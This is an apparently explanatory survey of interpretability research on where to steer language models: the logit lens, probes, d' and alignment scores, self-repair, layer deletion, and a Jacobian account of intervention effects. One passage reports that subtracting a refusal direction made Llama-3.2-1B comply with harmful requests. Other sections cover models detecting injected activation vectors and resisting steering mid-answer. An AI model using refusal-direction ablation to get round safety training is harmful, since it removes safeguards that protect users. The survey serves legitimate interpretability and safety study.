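The logit lens chose a nearly optimal layer each time. The trained probe chose a very poor layer for sequences, but its layer for sums gave 87% of the best effect. When probe accuracy is above 93% at every layer, which layer scores highest is partly luck. Always steering at layer 24 did nearly as well as the logit lens, except for geography, so the main practical lesson for this model is to steer at a late layer. The rows for word changes and analogies deserve less weight because their vectors depend on only four and three prompts with the target answer, respectively.

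Geography is the exception that led to the rule excluding the last layer. Its logit-lens accuracy was 28% at layer 25, the last layer, and 26% at layer 22. But steering at layer 25 had only 0.1% of the effect of steering at layer 22, the best layer for steering. Billa excludes the last layer because the logit lens gives unusual readings there in several models. With this rule, the method picks layer 22.

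A lens that decodes a model's layers more accurately can be worse at identifying where to steer. The tuned lens, which learns a translation for each layer, raised accuracy for geography at layer 22 from 26% to 70%. But steering at the layers it ranked highest gave 100% of the best effect for geography, 88% for word changes, 47% for sequences, 8% for analogies and a slightly negative effect for sums. Billa's explanation is that the steering vector gets no such translation, so it has to point towards the target word in the model's own output format.

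Logit-lens accuracy and steering effects both increase towards the output, so they could correlate merely because both depend on depth. Billa used three controls for this:

- Allowing for a straight-line trend with layer number left a correlation of 0.51 over the 130 combinations of layer and kind of answer. Within the five kinds, it ranged from 0.87 for sequences to 0.37 for geography, which was not statistically significant.
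- In 10,000 random shuffles of the steering effects between layers, none gave a correlation as high as the real one. Shuffling also destroys the trend with depth, however, so this test can't rule out depth as the cause.
- Where logit-lens accuracy was above zero, it still correlated with the effect of steering, while layer number alone did not distinguish good layers from bad ones.

Both curves stay near zero for most of the model and then jump. The first control subtracts a straight line, which does not remove this shared jump. The third control addresses the problem better because it leaves out the flat part, but Billa reports no figure for it.

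In Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, logit-lens accuracy again peaked in the last quarter of the layers. It correlated with steering for all three kinds of answer tested in each model (0.66 to 0.93). Billa also steered whole sentences from London to Paris. In Gemma-2-2B, a vector at layer 22 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", while the vector at layer 13, the middle of the model, left the text unchanged.

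Two differences between the experiments could explain why this seems to contradict the sweeps in which behaviours such as refusal responded best in the middle layers. First, Billa tested whether a vector made one particular word more likely, whereas a vector for sycophancy has to change which of two answers the model prefers, whatever letter or word stands for that answer. Second, the strength of the intervention differed, because Billa added each vector at its natural length, which is short wherever the two groups of activations hardly differ. In a sample of these vectors, the one for Europe versus Asia was 112.5 long and raised the probability of its target by 0.20, while the one for natural versus artificial was 2.4 long and had no effect. Some of the vectors could therefore have failed because they were too short.

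The logit lens also gives some indication of which properties one can steer at all. Billa tested 24 sets of questions with two possible answers, such as "metal" or "wood", in five models. The highest logit-lens accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. Many sets were close to zero on both measures, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Among the sets with an accuracy above 10%, the correlation was between 0.84 and 0.93 in three models but about 0.5 in the other two, including Gemma-2-2B.

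### Scores that predict a good layer

The logit lens works only when there is a single right word to look for, so researchers cannot use it to choose a layer for hallucination or sycophancy. Billa's test of refusal instead measured how well the refusal direction separates 40 harmful requests from 40 harmless ones. Across eight layers of Llama-3.2-1B, this separation had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the effect of steering. At the first layer, the direction classified 65% of the requests correctly, and subtracting it changed nothing. At layer 13 of 16, it classified all of them correctly, and subtracting it made the model comply.

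Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, tested a more precise measure of separation. They project the activations of both groups onto the steering direction and compute

`d' = |mean of group 1 − mean of group 2| / √(½ · (variance of group 1 + variance of group 2))`

The d' measure uses the direction of the steering vector, whereas a probe may use any direction that separates the groups. Unlike probe accuracy, d' also has no upper limit. If both groups follow a normal distribution with the same spread, a threshold halfway between their means classifies 84% of examples correctly at a d' of 2, 97.7% at 4 and 99.9% at 6. Above that, two layers can have very different d' values but almost the same accuracy. For three of the five behaviours that Hundia and colleagues studied, the highest d' values were between about 5 and 10.

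The experiments steered Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B at layers 10 to 31, with five strengths at each layer. On multiple-choice questions, steering at the layer with the highest d' achieved a median of 83% of the improvement at the best layer. Trying the three layers with the highest d' and keeping the best raised this to 97%, with 15 test runs instead of the 110 needed to try every layer. Some individual results were much worse. For hallucination in Llama, the layer with the highest d' achieved 27% of the improvement at the best layer, and for sycophancy, steering there left the model slightly worse than without steering.

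For free text, the result depended on the tokens used to build the vector:

| Activations used for the vector | Top layer by d' | Best of the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole response | 89% | 100% |
| Last token before the response | 80% | 99% |
| Last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

These are again medians, and some cases were much worse. For hallucination in Llama, with vectors from the last token before the response, steering at the top-ranked layer raised the judge's score from 0.28 to 0.44, while the best layer reached 0.97. The search also left out the first ten layers, where Billa found the largest mismatch between reading and steering. Hundia and colleagues compared the top-ranked layer, the top three and the best layer, but no random or fixed layer, so it is hard to tell how much of the 83% is due to d' and how much to steering having fairly similar effects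 across layers.

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, measured agreement between examples instead of separation. For each property, they took 500 pairs of contrasting prompts, computed the difference within each pair at the last token of the prompt, and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of differences. This alignment also shows how well an average represents the individual differences. If one scales all N differences to length 1 and averages them, then

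`length of the average² = (1 + (N − 1) · alignment) / N`

At a layer with low alignment, the differences mostly cancel out when averaged. The average of 500 differences has a length of 0.50 if the alignment is 0.25, but only 0.20 if the alignment is 0.04.

Layers with high alignment were more often good for steering, and the peak layer varied considerably between properties. When Robertson and colleagues searched only the 15 layers with the highest alignment, they needed 39.8% fewer trials on average to reach 95% of the best result found. The saving is useful, but it is a weak test of the alignment score because a good layer only has to be somewhere among the 15.

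Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LayerNavigator*, add separation and consistency together to choose several layers at once, where trying every combination is impractical. A 32-layer model has 4,960 possible sets of three layers. They report better results than with earlier ways of choosing. Their score has two terms, as Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, describe it:

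`score = (variance between the groups / total variance, along the steering direction) + average cosine between each difference and the steering vector`

Nguyen and colleagues propose a rival score that can rank layers in the opposite order. They treat the differences between paired examples as points and score each layer by the total length of the shortest tree connecting them. If the individual differences become more varied while their average stays the same, the tree gets longer but the separation falls. They propose that a good layer has a wide range of example-specific differences. They don't explain why a single average vector should work better there, so the case for the score is mainly empirical.

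The results are mixed. Nguyen and colleagues tested steering at a fixed strength on yes-or-no questions about six personality traits. The table shows the average probability of the intended answer, in percent, after steering one layer. The last column gives results for a variant that uses only the direction of each difference.

| Model | No steering | Random layer | Separation only | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, directions only |
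|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 73.8 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Llama 8B | 77.6 | 80.0 | 79.7 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.3 | 63.9 | 61.1 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 83.2 | 83.2 |

Nguyen and colleagues count 10 wins, one tie and four losses for their method against LayerNavigator when steering one, two or three layers at once, using the better of their two variants in each comparison. The main variant alone has seven wins, one tie and seven losses. The largest gains are all in Qwen2.5 3B with the variant that uses only directions. For conscientiousness, steering the three layers selected by this variant (33 to 35, the last three) reached 84.9%, compared with 51.6% for the three selected by LayerNavigator (21 to 23).

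The column for separation is harder to reconcile with the success of d'. For two groups of equal size, the separation term equals

`d'² / (d'² + 4)`

so it should rank layers in the same order as d', apart from differences in how the two studies scale the activations. Yet in three of the five models, choosing by separation did worse than choosing at random. One likely reason is the strength. Hundia and colleagues tried five strengths at the chosen layer, while Nguyen and colleagues used the same coefficient everywhere, which can be too weak at one layer and too strong at another. The questions and models also differed.

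Nguyen and colleagues also compared TopoSteer with a method that learns from trial runs which layers to steer for each prompt. Averaged over all five models and over steering one, two or three layers, this method scored 81.3% and the main variant of TopoSteer scored 78.9%, but the method with trial runs took about twice as long. In the main experiment, the TopoSteer variant that uses only directions averaged 81.5% over the same models and numbers of layers, so learning from trial runs had no clear advantage over that variant.

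### A wrong layer or a wrong direction

A vector may have no effect at a layer because no vector would work there, or because this one has the wrong direction. The second explanation could well account for Billa's failures at early layers. Sinii and colleagues improved another model's mathematics with a vector at layer 0, but they trained that vector instead of averaging activations.

One can separate the two explanations by keeping the layer fixed and changing only the direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen did this at layer 8 of Llama-2-7B in *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026). They trained probes to predict a person's year of birth from the activation at the last token of the name, using 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19". They then copied the component along the probe's direction from one person's activation into another's, for example from someone born in the 1980s to someone born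 in the 1920s. If the model uses that direction, its prediction should move from the 1920s towards the 1980s.

| How they found the direction | Error in reading the year | Error in the predicted decade after copying | Angle to the direction in the last row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.07 | 13.7 | 85° |
| Ridge regression | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26° |
| Training on the copying test itself | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

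Copying along the direction that predicts the year most accurately gives an error of 13.7, the same as copying nothing, so it has no detectable effect. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, predicts the year less accurately but finds a direction that works about as well for copying as one trained for that purpose. The layer is the same in all three cases.

Emneby and colleagues explain the difference by looking at the principal components, which are directions along which the activations vary independently of one another. For each component, the probe's weight is

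`weight = covariance with the year / (variance of the activations + λ/n)`

Here n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty, which is zero in ordinary regression. Suppose one component has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with the year, while another has a variance of 0.0001 and a chance covariance of 0.001. Ordinary regression gives them weights of 0.25 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the second component. With λ/n set to 1, the weights become 0.2 and 0.001.

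Two people hardly differ along such a low-variance component, so copying it barely changes the activation. The test therefore shows that changes of a naturally occurring size along this direction have no effect. A much larger push might still change the output, but it could also put the model in a state that ordinary text never produces.

Testing the probes on new people would have exposed the problem in Llama, where the ordinary probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 while the ridge probe's stayed almost the same. The same kind of test would have missed the problem in a small transformer trained on a simple random process. There, the ordinary probe was ten times more accurate than the ridge probe on new examples, but changes along its direction still had no effect. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by its effect on the model's output, so fitting the probe requires some intervention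 data. They tested one language model and one property, and their theory does not cover the classifiers that most probing studies use.

In other studies, the layer and the direction change together. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) examines cases where Minerva-7B, an Italian and English model, repeated a falsehood from the prompt. A probe for truth was 77% accurate at layer 10, but removing its direction restored no correct answers. Removing the Jacobian lens direction for the false word at layers 19 to 29 restored 11 of 25. Removing a random direction or that of an unrelated word restored none. An accurate probe can therefore give a direction that is useless for restoring correct answers. But because the probe's direction represents truth in general and the lens direction represents a particular word, the comparison doesn't show whether layer 10 itself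 was a poor place to intervene.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, report a similar mismatch in two models with separate pathways for understanding and generating images. Removing one direction associated with image generation mainly harmed spatial reasoning in text. Spatial information could also be read from the understanding pathway, but removing a single direction there, or any larger set they tried, did not have such a selective effect.

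However, removing a direction does not reliably show whether the model needs the information, because the model may also hold it elsewhere in the same layer. Jiang gives a minimal example in which the activation consists of two numbers that both equal y, and the probe reads the first. Setting the first number to zero disables that probe, but a new one can read y from the second. If the later layers also use the second number, the model is unaffected, and one might wrongly conclude that it does not need y.

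Jiang tested whether information remained after a probe's direction was removed by training a new probe after each removal. In the small models, the new probe was almost always as accurate as the old one. Jiang then repeated the cycle of fitting a probe and removing its direction until no probe did better than chance or 100 directions had been removed, and removed all of these directions together while the model ran. For two of the tasks, the model had lost at most 4.9% of its accuracy above chance when one direction was removed. It lost between 78% and 98% when the whole set was removed, in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, and at most 4% when equally many random directions were removed. The models therefore relied on information that had looked unused when only one direction was removed.

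The conclusion changed in the same way for two small pretrained models, although removing even 256 of 768 directions often left information that a probe could read. Jiang also found that in Pythia-160M, a 12-layer transformer trained further to track nested brackets, the probe was most accurate at layer 11, while removing its direction did the most damage at layer 7. In Pythia-410M and a pretrained Mamba model, damage also peaked at an earlier layer than accuracy. But Jiang removed one direction at a time in these tests, so removal may have done less damage at later layers because they hold more copies of the information. Comparing how much the model needs the information at each layer would require removing all the copies at every layer, which Jiang could not do within the limit on the number of directions removed.

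## What later layers do to a change made earlier

An intervention can also fail because later layers cancel part of the change or make up for a missing component. They may instead pass the change on. Several experiments have followed changes through a model to see which of these happens.

### How an injected vector fades

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, added vectors for concepts such as "dust" or "betrayal" to the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. They scaled every vector to length 1 and multiplied it by a fixed strength. At each later layer, they compared the altered state `h'` with the original state `h`:

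`similarity at layer l = cosine similarity (h'_l, h_l)`

`remaining component at layer l = (h'_l − h_l) · v`

Over the later layers, the similarity returned towards 1 and the remaining component along the injected vector decayed exponentially. Hahami and colleagues conclude that the model actively weakens the change.

A rise in cosine similarity between the residual streams with and without the change is poor evidence that later layers have corrected it, because the stream normally grows with depth. If a change of length 6 is at right angles to an original stream of length 10, the similarity is 10/√136 ≈ 0.86. If the original stream has grown to length 60 by a later layer and the change is still the same, the similarity is 60/√3636 ≈ 0.995. The model appears to have recovered even though no layer has corrected the change.

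The second measure is better because it does not depend on the length of the stream. The component along v can shrink only if later layers write something that points against it. Evidently they do, though Hahami and colleagues don't give a rate. The change may still affect the output as this component shrinks, because later layers may have converted it into other directions. Later layers also don't shrink every kind of change. In the closely related Llama-3-8B, Labiosa and colleagues found that the divergence caused by typos grows with depth.

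### Finding the altered sentence

Hahami and colleagues tested whether the model can make use of an injection. They listed ten short sentences in a prompt, added a vector at the tokens of one of them and asked which sentence contained the "injected thought". With an injection at layer 2, the model chose the right sentence in up to 88% of cases, compared with 10% by chance. Its best results were 76% at layer 3 and 65% at layer 4, and at layers 11 to 20 it did no better than chance. In a second task, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, the model had to say which of two sentences had received the stronger vector. It was right in up to 83% of cases at layer 3, but averaged only 47% at layers 15 to 30.

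Asking the model whether there was an injection gave misleading results. With the strongest vector at layer 0, the model seemed to detect the injection 97% of the time. But the same injection also pushed it towards "yes" on unrelated questions, such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?", by almost the same amount (3.22 logits, against 3.19 for the question about the injection). A general push towards "yes" can't help the model choose between ten sentences.

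Hahami and colleagues then followed an injection at layer 2 through the model, using five sentences instead of ten. In every trial, all 32 attention heads at layer 3 increased their attention from the final token most strongly towards the altered sentence. The answer took longer to form at the final token, where the logit lens favoured the right sentence number in 28% of cases at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20, compared with 20% expected by chance.

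Late injections plausibly fail because too few layers remain to form an answer. The other proposed reason, that the model weakens the vector before it can affect the output, would instead put early injections at a disadvantage, because an early vector passes through more layers that could weaken it. If each layer removed a tenth of what remained of the vector, about 5% of a vector added at layer 2 would reach the output, compared with 31% of one added at layer 20.

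The failures at later layers could also occur because the change was smaller relative to the activations there. The strength that worked best rose with depth, which fits this explanation. Some concepts reached 100% with a strength of 2 at layers 0 and 1, while the best results came with a strength of 5 at layers 2 and 3 and 8 at layer 4. Hahami and colleagues tried strengths up to 20, but without the lengths of the activations, it is unclear whether this was enough at the later layers. The weak effects there therefore don't show that the model actively corrects the change.

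The effect also depends on which token the vector is added to. If it is added to an earlier token, attention has to carry its effect to the final token, as with the landmark's name in the patching example. If it is added after the layers that do this, making it stronger would not help.

### Reporting an injected concept

In larger models, injections at later layers have worked best. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told Anthropic's Claude models that a researcher might inject a thought, and asked whether they detected one and what it was about. A reply counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was roughly two thirds of the way through the model. In 100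 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

When vectors were injected at even later layers, the model sometimes mentioned the concept without reporting an injection, or reported the injection only after writing the word for the concept. In one case it wrote that it detected nothing, described its mental state as feeling like its "typical amphitheaters", and then wrote that the word was out of place. We would expect this if a late vector acts mainly through the direct route.

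These results are compatible with those of Hahami and colleagues because the experiments used different tasks as well as different models. Lindsey added the vector at every token from just before the question to the end of the reply, so the model did not have to use attention to retrieve it from a distant sentence. The model also had to name the concept. Lindsey computed a separate vector at each layer, and those from early layers may not represent the concept well enough for the model to name it.

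The best layer for injection also varied between tests of the same model. In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply. When asked about the word, the model normally called it an accident. If Lindsey had also injected that word's vector at the tokens before the reply, the model tended to accept the word as intended. This effect was strongest at an earlier layer than the one that worked best for getting the model to report injected thoughts.

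*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tests detecting an injection separately from naming the injected concept. The experiments used 500 concepts and Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers. The model was best at detecting injections made in the middle layers. To test naming alone, the researchers began the model's reply with a statement that there was an injection and let the model fill in the concept. The model got better at this as the injection moved towards the late layers. It was best at both detecting and naming when the injection was at layer 37, a relative depth of 0.60. The peak for Opus 4.1 may have a similar explanation, since success there also required both.

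The researchers then traced how later layers turn a vector at layer 37 into a report:

1. In the layers just above the injection, many features of the MLPs respond to the vector. Which ones respond depends partly on the concept.
2. These features suppress a second group, mostly in layers 45 to 61, which normally favours the answer "No".
3. With the second group suppressed, the model can answer "Yes".

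Resetting the second group to its activity without an injection lowered the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming fell much less, from 57.7% to 46.2%, so it relies mostly on other components. Replacing the output of the MLP in layer 45 with its average from runs without an injection lowered detection from 39.0% to 24.2%, the largest effect of any single layer. Disabling the attention in any one layer had little effect. In this case, particular components in later layers compute a new answer from the vector, rather than only carrying or weakening it. The model acquires this mechanism in a stage of training that follows the basic next-word training. Before that later stage, it reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one.

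A model need not inspect its own states in any strong sense to detect an injected vector. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt to be obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B could tell injections from ordinary trials at better than chance, but they often reported an injection in this condition too. Even when "manipulated text" was available as a separate answer, the models couldn't tell this condition from an injection. A curve of detection by injection depth may therefore show where a vector produces a state that later layers treat as unusual, whatever its cause.

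### Self-repair after removing a component

Later layers also respond when something is missing. The best-known early evidence comes from McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, who studied a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. On 1,209 factual prompts, they measured the importance of each attention layer for the predicted word in two ways:

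- The direct effect is the amount that the layer's output adds to the word's logit through the output matrix, with everything else held fixed.
- The total effect is the drop in the logit when they replace the layer's output with its output on a different prompt and let all later layers respond.

One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, because later layers lose an input they may need. In most layers it was smaller, so the later layers must have made up for part of the loss:

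`drop in the logit = direct effect − compensation by later layers`

Later layers compensated most when a middle layer was removed, making up for about 70% of its lost contribution to the logit. If a middle layer adds 2 to the logit directly, removing its output lowers the logit by only about 0.6. Compensation was incomplete on average, so removing a layer still lowered the logit somewhat.

Part of the compensation came from other attention layers. In one example, McGrath and colleagues removed the attention output of layer 18, and the attention in layer 20 contributed more than before. They named this the Hydra effect. The rest of the compensation came from late MLPs that normally lower the logit of the leading word. These MLPs lowered it less when the word had less support. Attention accounted for more of the compensation after removals in early layers, while nearly all of it came from the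 MLPs after a removal at layer 23.

A toy model with a single number shows why removal alone can't distinguish the two mechanisms. Let the output be

`y = x + f`

where x comes from an earlier component and f from a later one. Suppose x is normally 5. With pure erasure, f is always −x, so y is 0 whether x is present or not. With pure self-repair, f is 0 as long as x is 5 and becomes 5 if x is missing, so y is always 5. Removing x changes nothing in either case. Yet in the first case x never contributed to the output, while in the second it normally supplied all of it.

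Compensation was weak at both ends of the model. Removing an early attention layer did great damage even though its direct effect was close to zero, because much of the later processing depends on it. Removing a layer near the output did damage about equal to its direct effect, because few layers were left to compensate.

Studies of single attention heads found the same two mechanisms. *Copy Suppression* (2023) covers a task in which GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence with the right name, and three heads do most of the copying. When these heads were disabled, two later heads suppressed the name less than they normally do, which accounted for 39% of the repair. Backup heads, which work differently, also contributed. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extends the finding from special tasks to ordinary text. In several model families and sizes, later layers partly made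 up for the loss of many heads when each was removed on its own, especially heads in the later part of the model.

If the erasing MLPs lower a word's logit more when the residual stream promotes that word more strongly, they should also cancel part of a steering vector that promotes it. McGrath and colleagues found roughly linear responses, which makes this plausible, but they removed components rather than adding vectors. If the MLPs do cancel part of the vector, some apparent resistance to steering would be ordinary negative feedback, not a mechanism for detecting interference.

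### Models that recover partway through an answer

All of this compensation happens while the model computes a single token, but in a longer answer a model can also react to what it has already written. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them towards an unrelated topic at every token of the answer. They looked for answers that broke off with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and started again. They set the strength of each steering vector so that the first attempts scored about 30 out of 100.

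With steering, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its answers, and in 3.8% of all answers the last attempt was better than the first. Four smaller models from the Llama and Gemma families recovered in this way less than 1% of the time. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart.

The model does not need to detect the steering vector to restart an off-topic answer. McKenzie and colleagues took off-topic openings written by the steered model and had the same model continue them without steering. It restarted more often than in comparable steered runs (7.0% to 13.5%, compared with 2% to 3%), and about 95% of its restarts improved the answer, compared with about 50% under steering. Reading the off-topic text is evidently enough to trigger a restart, and continued steering makes it harder for the model to restart and to correct its answer.

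It is less clear how the steered model stays on the subject afterwards, with the vector still in place. McKenzie and colleagues compared 447 successful recoveries with two other kinds of steered text and scored how relevant each was to the question:

| Steered text | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| Written with no opening supplied | 8.7 |
| Written after an on-topic opening of matching length | 30.4 |
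| The model's own text after a successful restart | 54.5 |

Having on-topic text to continue from appears to explain about half of the improvement. The other half could come from the wording of the correction or from an internal mechanism. Selection could also explain part of it, because the last row includes only attempts that had already improved on the first one, while the texts in the other rows were not filtered this way. There is some evidence that internal components matter. Switching off 26 features linked to being on or off topic reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5%, while switching off random features did not reduce recoveries.

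These rates are hard to generalise because of how the layers were chosen. McKenzie and colleagues steered the 70B model at layer 33 of 80, using vectors from a sparse autoencoder at layer 50. They chose layer 33 because it gave better results and clearer recoveries, and they acknowledge that this could introduce bias. For Gemma-2-27B, they ran the experiments at two layers and kept the one with more recoveries. The rates therefore describe layers that gave favourable results, and the study does not report how recovery varies with depth.

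The mismatch between layers 33 and 50 does not seem to cause the recovery, since the model also recovered in 3.6% of answers when steered with vectors computed at layer 33 from the titles of Wikipedia articles. But the choice of layer could explain some of the difference between models. The 70B model was steered at a relative depth of 0.41 and Llama-3.1-8B at 0.59. If steering at an earlier layer leaves more processing in which the model can correct itself, as the paper suggests, the larger model had an advantage apart from its size.

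### Deleting and swapping whole layers

Removing or moving an entire layer is a much larger change. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) either deleted one layer or swapped two neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The altered models kept 72% to 95% of the original prediction accuracy without retraining. Swapping did less harm than deleting, and models with more layers were more robust.

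The exceptions were layers at the start and end of the model. Deleting or moving the first layer ruined the predictions in every model, probably because that layer turns the raw token vectors into a form that later layers depend on. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia but changed GPT-2's predictions little. Lad and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-2's robustness comes from its training, which randomly switched off parts of the network, or from its architecture.

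A small effect from deleting a middle layer does not mean that the layer does little, since later layers may make up for its loss. The effect also depends on what takes the place of the missing layer. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, compared two tests of whether a pair of layers is equivalent:

- Replacement copies the weights of one layer over those of the other, so the model runs one layer twice and loses the other.
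- Interchange makes the two layers trade places, so the model still runs both, but in a different order.

Garcia measured how far each change moved the model's output probabilities, using the KL divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes. Interchange never moved them further than replacement, as expected, since interchange keeps every layer. The two tests sometimes identified different layers as redundant. In Qwen3-8B, deleting the layers that looked redundant under replacement did several times more damage than deleting those that looked redundant under interchange. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the damage was about the same whichever test was used to choose the layers.

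Similar activations are an even less reliable sign that a layer can be deleted with little harm. Garcia selected layer 7 of Qwen3-8B for deletion because its activations resembled those of another layer. Deleting it raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) by 9.6%, while deleting layer 17, selected with the interchange test, raised it by 2.5%. Deleting three layers raised perplexity by 24.3% when they were selected by similar activations and by 10.2% when they were selected with the interchange test.

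The middle layers still appear partly interchangeable. In GPT-2 Medium (24 layers), nine of the ten most similar pairs under replacement were within layers 4 to 8, with a divergence of about 0.04, compared with 2.60 for layers 0 and 1. Garcia also reports a divergence above 2 for every pair that includes the last layer, but this conflicts with the statement that layers 0 and 1 are the only neighbours with a divergence above 0.10. There is therefore good evidence that the first layer is special, but how much the last layer differs from its neighbours seems to depend on the model.

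### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues combined the deletion results with other measurements, also including Microsoft's Phi models, and proposed that models process text in four stages:

| Stage | Proposed work | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization, in the first layers | Combine tokens into words and names | Deleting the first layer ruins the output, and attention focuses more on nearby tokens than it does later |
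| Feature engineering, up to about the middle | Work out properties of the text from its context | Probes improve, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction |
| Prediction ensembling, from about the middle | Turn these properties into candidates for the next word | Neurons that promote particular words become common, and the logit lens approaches the final prediction |
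| Residual sharpening, in the last layers | Remove leftover information and adjust the model's confidence | Neurons that suppress particular words outnumber those that promote them, and the MLPs write their largest outputs |

The name of the third stage reflects the idea that many components contribute to predicting the next word, so losing one does little harm. Lad and colleagues ran a small test of this idea by training probes to predict whether the next token would be the ending "-ing". Probes using several promoting or suppressing neurons did better than probes using one.

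The shift around the middle has the best support because two different measurements show it. Logit lens predictions start to approach the model's final prediction at about the depth where the promoting neurons appear. These neurons are most common at a relative depth of about 0.85, after which the suppressing neurons become more common. The last stage varies between models. In some Pythia models, the prediction becomes less certain in the final layers, so the suppressing neurons there may reduce overconfidence instead of sharpening the prediction.

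Lad and colleagues warn that the stages overlap and that their curves average over a million tokens, which can hide what happens to a particular kind of token. This may apply to the two-step questions that Biran and colleagues studied. In Pythia 12B, they could read the final answer well before the middle of the model, where the first concrete predictions should appear according to the stages. But their patching method may recover an answer before it is in a form that the logit lens can decode.

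## Whether one account fits all the findings

No published account predicts the best layer for steering, patching and weight editing alike. The closest is a standard approximation from calculus, which splits the effect of an intervention into the size of the change, its direction and the response of the later layers. Many disagreements between experiments arise because all three differed at once. But using the approximation requires measurements of the later layers, so it is better at explaining how an effect varies with depth than at predicting this for a new model.

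### The effect of a small change

Let the outcome m be any number that depends on the final state, such as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Just after layer l, add a vector αv to the stream, where v has length 1 and α is the size of the addition. The stream carries the change past the next layer, and that layer's output also changes because its input did. For a small change, this second effect is approximately a matrix times the change. The matrix is the block's Jacobian, `B_k` for block k, and it holds the amount by which each output number moves per unit of each input number. So a change δ passes through layer k as

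`δ_k ≈ (I + B_k) · δ_(k-1)`

where the identity matrix `I` represents the stream's direct route. Applying this to every layer above l, and multiplying by the gradient g of the outcome at the last layer, gives

`J_(l→L) = (I + B_L) · … · (I + B_(l+1))`

`change in m ≈ α · g · J_(l→L) · v`

If the effect has to travel between tokens, the vectors in this formula must cover all the tokens at once. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) computed `I + B_k` at each of 32 layers for 1,000 activations, but for one token in isolation. These matrices leave out attention between tokens, so they cannot explain why a change at "Louvre" stops mattering partway up the model.

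The product `g · J_(l→L)` is itself a vector, `r_l`, which points in the direction where the outcome is most sensitive at layer l. With it, the formula becomes

`change in m ≈ α · |r_l| · cos(v, r_l)`

Here α is the dose, `|r_l|` is the downstream gain for the best possible direction, and the cosine is the share of that gain obtained along v. When the cosine is negative, steering moves the outcome the wrong way. This may explain why Nguyen and colleagues found that steering an 8B Llama model at some layers lowered its performance below the unsteered model's. In a sweep at equal relative dose, α is proportional to the length of the activation, so activation length also affects the shape of the curve.

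The same formula covers the other interventions. In patching, αv is the difference between the two runs at the patched location. In a ROME edit, it is the vector that the edited matrix adds when the subject appears, and the search fits both its direction and its size to the layer. The formula does not include probe accuracy. Probe accuracy depends on how activations at layer l differ between prompts, which the layers up to l determine, whereas `r_l` depends on the layers after l.

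The formula does not say whether gain rises or falls with depth. *Chaos in reason* (2026) gives the change in length across one block:

`|(I + B)δ|² = |δ|² + |Bδ|² + 2 δ · Bδ`

A block shrinks the change only if its response points against the change strongly enough. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *AG-REPA*, warn that the effects of many blocks, multiplied together, may enlarge, preserve or shrink a change, so early layers need not be the most sensitive. In the audio-generating model they studied, the first three layers did the most to determine the output, although the deepest held the richest information.

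Even within one model, whether the effect rises or falls between layers can depend on the unit used to measure the intervention's size. Billa added small random vectors in Gemma-2-2B and measured how far the logits moved per unit of vector length. For sums, the figure was 699 at layer 22 and 415 at layer 24, a fall of 40%. But Khan and colleagues give activation lengths of about 75 and 188 at these layers, so a vector 1% as long as the activation would move the logits by about 524 at layer 22 and 780 at layer 24, a rise of almost half. These figures are rough because the two studies used different prompts, but changing the unit is clearly enough to reverse the trend.

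### Tests on real models

In *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026) tested the formula on GPT-2-large, a 36-layer model from 2019. For ten classification tasks, including film reviews and hate speech, they computed a difference-of-means vector at every layer. They reduced each layer's state to 32 directions and predicted the vector's effect from a product of Jacobians. Then they added the vector, with a length of 0.1, at the last token of new prompts and measured the effect. Across layers, the predicted and measured effects had rank correlations of 0.99 or 1.00. For some tasks the effect rose towards the output, while for others it was roughly level from the middle layers onwards, so no single depth was best for every task.

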